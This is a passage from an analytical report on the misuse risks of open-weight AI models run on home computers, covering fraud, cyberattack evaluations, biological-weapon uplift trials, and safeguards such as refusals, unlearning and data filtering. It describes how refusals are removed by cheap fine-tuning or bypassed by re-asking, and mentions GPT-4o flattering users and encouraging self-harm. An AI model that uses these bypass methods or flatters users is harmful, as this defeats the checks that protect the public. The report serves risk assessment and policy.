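| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing 8 hours of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 100–1,000 |
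| Recognising objects during 4 hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Writing the posts for the Brexit campaign | 10,000–600,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

By this formula, the campaign needs more computing than the call centre or the email filter. The figure for the filter is also too low, because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 instead of 10 million. With the correct total, the filter needs about as much computing as the smallest version of the campaign. The practical conclusion still holds, because the computing needs of crime and ordinary business overlap so much that no limit on computing power could separate them.

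Reports of fraud rarely identify the model used. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023 and the security company SlashNext's estimate that phishing rose 1,265% over roughly the first year of ChatGPT. Neither figure measures how many of the messages came from a language model, let alone from one on a home computer. In a survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of American adults said that they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam, but people can't reliably tell whether a voice on a call is synthetic.

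Local inference probably explains little of the fraud so far. Generating the text for a whole campaign, around 10 million tokens, would cost a few dollars through a hosting company, and an ordinary chatbot will help write a polite email about an overdue invoice because the request doesn't show that the invoice is fake. Running a model locally becomes more useful to fraudsters as hosted services get better at recognising campaigns and closing accounts. Puri mentions that OpenAI has already shut out hackers who used its models, which makes an offline model more attractive to them.

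### Cyberattack

Attackers had many automated tools before language models, and they can also use closed models until the provider notices. The marginal risk depends on how much an open model adds to these options, and on whether attackers need one that runs on consumer hardware.

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and they cover large models. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

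AISI used two kinds of test. The first has 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code, at four levels of difficulty that range from technically minded beginner to expert with more than ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

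In the second kind of test, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these networks has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so a real company would be harder to attack.

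Safeguards made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

Of the two models, only GLM-5.2 fits on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than twice as large and would need roughly 900 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 is larger still. It has since beaten GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but remains far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

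GLM-5.2 would also be slow at home, but not too slow to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. With Claude Opus, that many tokens cost about $85, a price so low that most of them must have been text the model had already read and stored. If GLM-5.2 read 3 million new tokens and wrote 1 million, which roughly fits that price, reading would take about 4 hours and writing about 16 at the speeds people have reported for it on the previous Mac Studio. The attempt would actually take longer, because the model slows down as its text grows. A 4-bit copy might also make more mistakes than the hosted copies AISI tested.

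AISI estimates that the same attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at the developer's advertised prices, so an attacker would run this model at home mainly for privacy. AISI's estimate of the lag can't be applied to models small enough to run on a gaming card, because AISI published no results for them.

Small models can recognise some serious software flaws if they are given the code that contains them. In April 2026, Anthropic publicised several old flaws that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. The security company AISLE then gave the relevant code to eight other models, and all eight spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion active parameters and fits on an ordinary gaming card. AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws with AI, concluded that the system around a model matters more than the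 model.

Critics objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by picking out the faulty code. Mythos Preview had to find it in an entire operating system. A model that flags code too readily would also pass a test made up only of faulty code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them with a serious flaw, and a small model flags all five but also 10% of the sound ones. Its user gets about 1,000 alarms, all but five of them false. At 2,000 tokens per function, an RTX 5090 could go through the whole program in about ten hours by running ten conversations at once, but someone would then have to check the alarms. An expert could use such a list, as could a good program that tests each suspected flaw automatically, but a beginner probably couldn't.

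After recognising a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it reliably. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that even the largest open models have trouble doing this in the hardest cases.

Malware can also use a model while it runs. In August 2025, the security company ESET described PromptLock, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. The model wrote new scripts for each target computer, which makes the malware harder to recognise by comparing it with earlier samples. PromptLock was a prototype by researchers at New York University, and ESET had not seen it in a real attack.

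If malware uses a language model through a company's API, the company can disable every copy by blocking the account. An open-weight model removes this weakness. It could run on the victim's computer, but a file of more than 10 gigabytes and a busy graphics card might attract attention. The malware can instead contact a machine that the attacker controls, or one of the thousands of home computers whose owners have accidentally opened Ollama to the internet.

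The best-documented real attacks have used hosted models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug, which it linked to Russian state hackers. LameHug got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That model would fit on a gaming graphics card, but the hackers used it through Hugging Face's API. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

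This record is skewed toward attacks that used hosted models, because companies like Anthropic can report misuse of their servers, but nobody can report what attackers run at home. The confirmed cases show that attackers don't need local models, but not how many attackers use them.

### Defensive uses

Defenders have good reasons to run models locally. A company may not want to send unpublished source code or the records of a break-in to an outside provider. Security staff also need to examine malicious code, but some hosted models misclassify their requests as seeking help with an attack.

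Much defensive work needs little hardware. The phishing filter in Puri's comparison has about 500 million parameters, which take up one gigabyte at 16 bits. A gaming card could screen a day's email for 1,000 people in a few minutes, even with the corrected count of 10 million tokens. Puri also suggests models that warn people during a call that a voice is synthetic. These could run on a phone, so nobody else would have to listen to the conversation, but Puri doesn't test how well they would work.

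Defenders searching for software flaws have some advantages over attackers with the same model. They often have the full source code, know how the program should behave, and can run a small model over every change before release. A long list of false alarms is less of a burden to programmers who know the code. Cheaper models could also let defenders check far more code for the same money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

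But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. An attacker needs only one vulnerable computer, so a defender has to fix them all. Puri notes that many organisations lack the staff and money to use defensive tools, and a free model doesn't change that.

The benefit to defenders also depends on which models they can already use. Most companies can use the best closed models, which find software flaws better than any model that runs on consumer hardware, so a small open model adds little for them. It adds more for organisations that must keep their data in-house or can't afford a hosted service for routine checks.

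Local models help defenders less against image abuse. Websites can scan uploaded images, but no scanner checks an image that stays on the computer where someone made it. The police may find it if they seize the computer, but by then the person may have shared it many times.

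## Evidence on biological weapons

A biological attack would probably involve only a few people but could kill millions, whereas image abuse and fraud involve many offenders who each harm a limited number of people. The possibility of such an attack dominates the debate about catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, and in most of them people used closed models on a company's servers.

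### Few attackers, very high harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies one scenario, in which a group of at most five people makes a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Bioterrorism has been very rare, and the most common explanation is that it is technically difficult. An attacker has to pick a pathogen that would spread, make it in a laboratory, and avoid detection for months. The laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from a teacher rather than from written instructions.

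Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a future where AI has lowered two of these barriers. In that future, AI helps attackers plan and enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Today | With the future model |
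|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 (about 150–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The ranges are very wide because there have been so few attacks to learn from. Even so, in these estimates, an increase of less than one percentage point in the yearly chance adds thousands of expected deaths.

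In Righetti's model, this kind of AI help doubles the number of people with a laboratory doctorate who could make the virus, from 30,000 to 60,000, and raises the number with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering from 200,000 to 2.2 million. Righetti puts the share of these people who would try at well under one in a million per year. But an AI model that gave such help would mostly empower people with little training, for whom it matters whether the model runs on a home computer.

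Some people doubt that such a model is close. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that scientific theory has rarely led to a working biological weapon and that a skilled searcher can already find much, if not all, of the information online. If so, a language model adds little unless it can also help with the practical work.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, questioned two versions of the open-weight language model Llama 2 70B. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests. The other version, whose makers had removed its refusals for about $200,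 nearly always tried to answer.

After one to three hours, none of the participants had all the information they needed, although one came very close. The model also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of their time. Gopal and colleagues worried mainly about later models, arguing that a more capable model would make fewer mistakes and that no refusal training would protect the public once its weights were released.

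The experiment supports the claim about refusals, but it can't show how much the model helped. Every participant had both versions of the model and web search, so there was no group with only web search to compare them with. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical review of the sources behind a proposal to ban powerful open-weight models, made this its main objection. It found that, apart from Anthropic's statements about data outsiders couldn't see, the evidence came from a single experiment without a control group.

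*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared biological attack plans made by small teams that had a language model and the internet with plans made by teams that had only the internet. Experts judged the plans, and RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. In a separate trial, according to *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, experts who used a less restricted GPT-4 scored 0.88 and 0.82 points higher on two measures than experts without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

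Neither trial is conclusive, as Walsh (2024) warned, noting that RAND had recruited only 15 groups. With so few groups, a trial can easily miss a moderate effect. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* points out that RAND admitted another weakness of the method, which is that the result depended heavily on who was in each group. Both trials tested planning and knowledge but not laboratory skill.

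### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

People can retrain an open-weight model after release, so testing only the original version may underestimate the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for misuse before its release. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

To test an open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's own methods. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to answer biological questions using a web browser. They kept the resulting weights private.

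The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, in a version without refusals, to simulate access by someone who had got around its safeguards. The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. This table shows how the retrained gpt-oss-120b did on OpenAI's four biological tests.

| Test | Human score | Against the human score | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
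|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Lower | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory instructions | 54% (strong experts) | Lower | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory instructions | 36.4% (strong experts) | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

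The model did best on written knowledge and worst on problems that come up in practical work. OpenAI ran four further tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. On these, the model scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. They called the marginal risk small but, like Bengio and colleagues, warned that small increases can add up.

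The comparison probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss over other open-weight models, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models and mostly tested them without a browser. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss with better data or more elaborate software. Using more compute for inference, by having the model answer the same question many times and choose its most common answer, did not improve its scores.

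The open-weight models available for comparison also improved while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), R1-0528 was at first the main open-weight model in the comparison. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, both good enough to compete with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished testing before their release, the same model would have seemed to add more risk.

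The cyberattack half of the study found even less improvement. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training on hacking puzzles raised its scores only slightly. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed any of the attacks on simulated networks.

OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High threshold. The company also asked outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the AI testing organisation METR, to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. But outsiders can't repeat the central experiment exactly, because it used OpenAI's private training software and some private data.

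### What the result means for home computers

The model OpenAI tested, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, but most of the open-weight models in the comparison don't. At 4.5 bits per weight, R1-0528 needs about 380 gigabytes and Kimi K2 more than 560. OpenAI's conclusion that similar open-weight models already existed was therefore true for someone who could rent a server, but less true for someone with only a laptop, for whom gpt-oss-120b may have been a larger advance than OpenAI's comparison indicates. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running a model could affect marginal risk and that they didn't measure it.

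They also didn't retrain the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model card gives its scores on general tests:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench, conversations about health | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 14.9 | 10.9 |
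| The same exam, with tools such as a browser | 19.0 | 17.3 |

The small model reasons nearly as well as the large one but knows much less. If the large model stayed below the High threshold after malicious fine-tuning, the small one almost certainly would too. The study doesn't establish whether the small model added any risk beyond that of other models of its size.

The last two rows suggest that a small model can make up for some of its missing knowledge by looking things up. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their retrained model's improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. But a model that browses the web sends requests to search engines and websites, which may keep records of them. A person who kept the computer offline to stay hidden would lose the benefit of the browser.

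### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

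The participants could use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) succeeded in the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference just missed statistical significance.

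Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models make success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half.

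Even the top of that range matters when the harm is so severe. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a 2.62-fold increase would bring the rate to about 17%. That is a rise of more than ten percentage points, roughly what the model in Righetti's scenario achieves. The comparison is crude, because the trial's tasks were simpler than a real attempt. Still, the trial makes an effect of that size look unlikely without quite ruling it out. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.)

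People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, so more of them might have finished with more time. But the models often gave wrong details about one of the central tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text.

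The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to hide their work or combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

None of the participants ran a model locally, but models that run on home computers have since caught up with some of the ones they used. Participants had GPT-5 for the last two weeks of the trial. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on a general index but did far worse on factual knowledge. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a home model could have helped a novice in spring 2026, though it may overstate the help.

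### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used models from the same period and found a much larger effect. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or solved biology-related programming problems, and some had up to 13 hours. None of the work took place in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio, which somewhat exaggerates the difference: accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. On a virology problem-solving test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative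 to them. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

In one task, models made no clear difference: the group with models scored 53%, and the group without scored 58%. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, which a model could have helped with. If they are right, some of the benefit on other tasks came from help finding information rather than understanding it.

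This study and the laboratory trial both used models from mid-2025, but the models helped novices a great deal with written questions and much less, if at all, with practical work. High scores on written biology tests are therefore weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

Nearly 90% of the participants given access to models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so a local model that didn't refuse requests might have added little for them. But they were study volunteers with no reason to fear being noticed.

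### Which tested models run at home

Most evaluations don't account for where a model can run. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (August 2026) assessed the biosecurity risks of 32 large and small models, at least five of which fit on one gaming graphics card when compressed to 4 bits.

| Model | Study | Size at about 4 bits | Consumer machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Gopal and colleagues | 39 GB | Laptop with 64 GB |
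| gpt-oss-120b | Wallace and colleagues | 65 GB | Laptop with 128 GB |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Wallace and colleagues | 380 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| Kimi K2 | Wallace and colleagues | 560 GB | No single machine |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 4–8 GB | Ordinary gaming computer |
| Qwen3-30B, QwQ-32B | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 17–18 GB | Gaming card with 24 GB or more |
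| o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 | Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Closed | None |

The five small models date from April 2025 or earlier, and Qwen3.8 27B is far more capable than any of them. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* also ran its open-weight models on data-centre chips with default settings. Its results apply to the original models, while most people at home would use a compressed copy, which might refuse more or less often.

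All of these studies concern general language models. Biologists also use specialised models to design proteins and other molecules. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most of these specialised models are open source and have no safeguards. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, expects general AI agents to soon operate such tools for people who couldn't use them alone. A novice with a home computer could then get designs that the language model couldn't produce by itself, but would still have to physically make what was designed.

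### What a private model adds

Running a model at home mainly gives an attacker secrecy, because no company can notice a suspicious series of biological questions and report the customer. This secrecy covers only the questions that stay on the machine. The attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment, and some suppliers check their orders.

A private user can also ask unlimited questions, but this seems to add less. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. An RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model could generate that many in about four hours. Hong and colleagues could check whether heavier use went with more success in only one task, and there heavier users were not clearly more successful. The novices lacked correct answers and practical skill, and more answers from the same model wouldn't have given them either.

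A local model can't supply a laboratory, materials or practical skills, and the evidence so far suggests that its advice and the secrecy of running it locally aren't enough for a beginner to succeed. The extra chance of success in the marginal-risk formula may therefore stay close to zero for beginners, however many of them can run the model. A skilled group that already has a laboratory would probably benefit more from the secrecy than from the advice.

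That could change as small models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High in biology. If models that run on home computers lag in biology by the same amount as on general benchmarks, at most about 15 months, they would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about October 2026. Their weaker factual knowledge may have delayed this, and good scores on general tests can't show whether it has happened. To find out, testers would have to retrain a current small model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and then see whether it helps novices in a laboratory.

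## Safeguards and release decisions when anyone can run a copy

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to figure out which safeguards will still work on other people's computers. Most safeguards around hosted models won't, because they run on the provider's machines. The main remaining options are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and to make attacks harder to carry out in the outside world.

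### Controls that need a provider

Service filters, account checks and usage monitoring all depend on a provider running the model for the user. Account checks and monitoring have no equivalent when users run the model on their own computers. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, such as a smaller model that screens prompts and answers. Tse and colleagues see some value in this, because it prevents accidental misuse and deters people with little skill. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

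Developers also cannot withdraw a model once people have their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

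A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows a model produced a text or image. Some programs add it while they choose each token, so someone running the model locally can switch it off. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model. Watermarks in the weights still help researchers trace how altered copies spread.

Licences work against identifiable companies with something to lose, but they do very little to stop anonymous users. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often don't carry over when people modify a model and upload the result.

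### Refusals and unlearning

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they reach the user's computer, but they are easy to remove by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can prompt the model itself to write the harmful examples needed for this, instead of collecting them.

Unlearning is little better. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. In one case cited by Tse and colleagues, ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough. Unlearning had apparently left the knowledge in the model and only made it harder to reach.

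Tamper-resistant training is meant to solve this by preparing a model to withstand later fine-tuning. Inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones last several hundred steps, and models that last longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and also found that current tamper-resistance defences mostly fail. The most damaging attack was usually fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts.

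### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. About 8% of the documents contained enough of them to be flagged, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of these. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

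O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology, a safer stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

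Then they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

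But a filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning removed that protection, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A home user can easily give a model a folder of scientific papers, though O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model. A model with knowledge of the subject might still be better at finding and combining documents, as human experts are, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

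The fine-tuning is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one run at about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stress how long the models resisted. Either way, the computing cost won't stop anyone. The attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle those are.

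### Later tests of data filtering

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did as well as before on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, while the family that includes influenza showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance and cost at most about $80 in rented H100 time.

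In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

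| Parameters | Filtering whole documents | The same, plus unlearning | Filtering single tokens | Filtering plus suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the necessary fine-tuning by about 20 for the largest model tested, and the advantage grew with model size. The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes an H100 about 40 seconds, by Maiwald and colleagues' conversion. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed models also ended up no worse at medical questions than the models with token filtering. The method would have to work far better on large models to matter, and nobody has tried it on one.

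Token filtering comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The method removes medical words and passages from training documents and keeps the rest. In their tests at 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning. The gap in the table is much smaller, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered data.

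Another approach is to steer dangerous knowledge into a separate set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that such a model resisted fine-tuning as well as a strictly filtered one. The developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users, which filtering doesn't allow.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as writing insults. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both sides need the same knowledge. It would not help against fraud, since a model that can write a polite business email can write a fraudulent one. Filtering also has to be done carefully. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective.

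Filtering is the strongest safeguard a developer can build into released weights, but a determined person can remove it for less than the price of a new graphics card. It works better against people who download the official file and lack the skill to change it, until someone uploads an altered copy.

### Model hosts and barriers outside AI

Sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to carry altered copies of models and can ask people to identify themselves before downloading a sensitive one. Tse and colleagues consider such platforms among the main places where anyone can still apply controls after release. But according to Casper and colleagues, the sites carry so many models that they struggle to find the ones that break their rules.

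Safeguards outside AI don't depend on where the model runs. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, and the check works equally well whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a local one or a textbook. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of this kind among the measures that make a society more resilient. The checks have to be mandatory because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't do them.

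Software fixes work in the same way. Once a company has installed a fix, a model's information about the old flaw is no use for attacking that company. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, though, so spending on faster updates may reduce the risk from local models more than further refusal training would. Image abuse has no comparable barrier, because the offender doesn't need supplies or access to anyone else's computer.

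### What training thresholds measure

Laws on powerful AI mostly use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to cover. Above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes. A common estimate of the number is:

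> training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The memory needed to run a model depends on its total number of parameters and the bits used per weight, so a model trained with less compute can need more memory. Rahman gives training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. Only Llama is above the EU threshold. But at 4.5 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, needs about 377 gigabytes of memory, while Llama needs about 228.

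A small model can stay below the threshold even after very long training. By the formula, a dense model with 27 billion parameters could train on about 62 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. It would still fit on a gaming card. Quantisation doesn't change the operation count, although it can determine whether a model runs on a laptop.

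Fine-tuning takes very little compute by comparison. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the EU's figure. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's rules if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or systemic risk. To enforce those duties, a regulator would first have to find that person.

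The thresholds are useful because they identify developers who may have built a very capable model and impose duties before release, when the developer can still change or withhold it, but they don't indicate who will be able to run the model.

### Governing use without a provider

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines whether regulators could control how people run models instead of how companies train them. None of the threshold rules it reviews sets any duty based on inference. It rates 20 possible mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify what a system is doing and seven enforce limits. Large providers already have working technology for 15 of them, including counting each customer's tokens, tracing requests to an account, filtering answers, limiting the rate of requests and suspending a model.

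Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as ready, based on evidence from four commercial services, but treats local use as a gap in their coverage and doesn't rate it separately. When a model runs on a user's own computer, no one else is there to operate the mechanisms. A program on that computer could count tokens, for example, but it would report them to a regulator only if the user let it.

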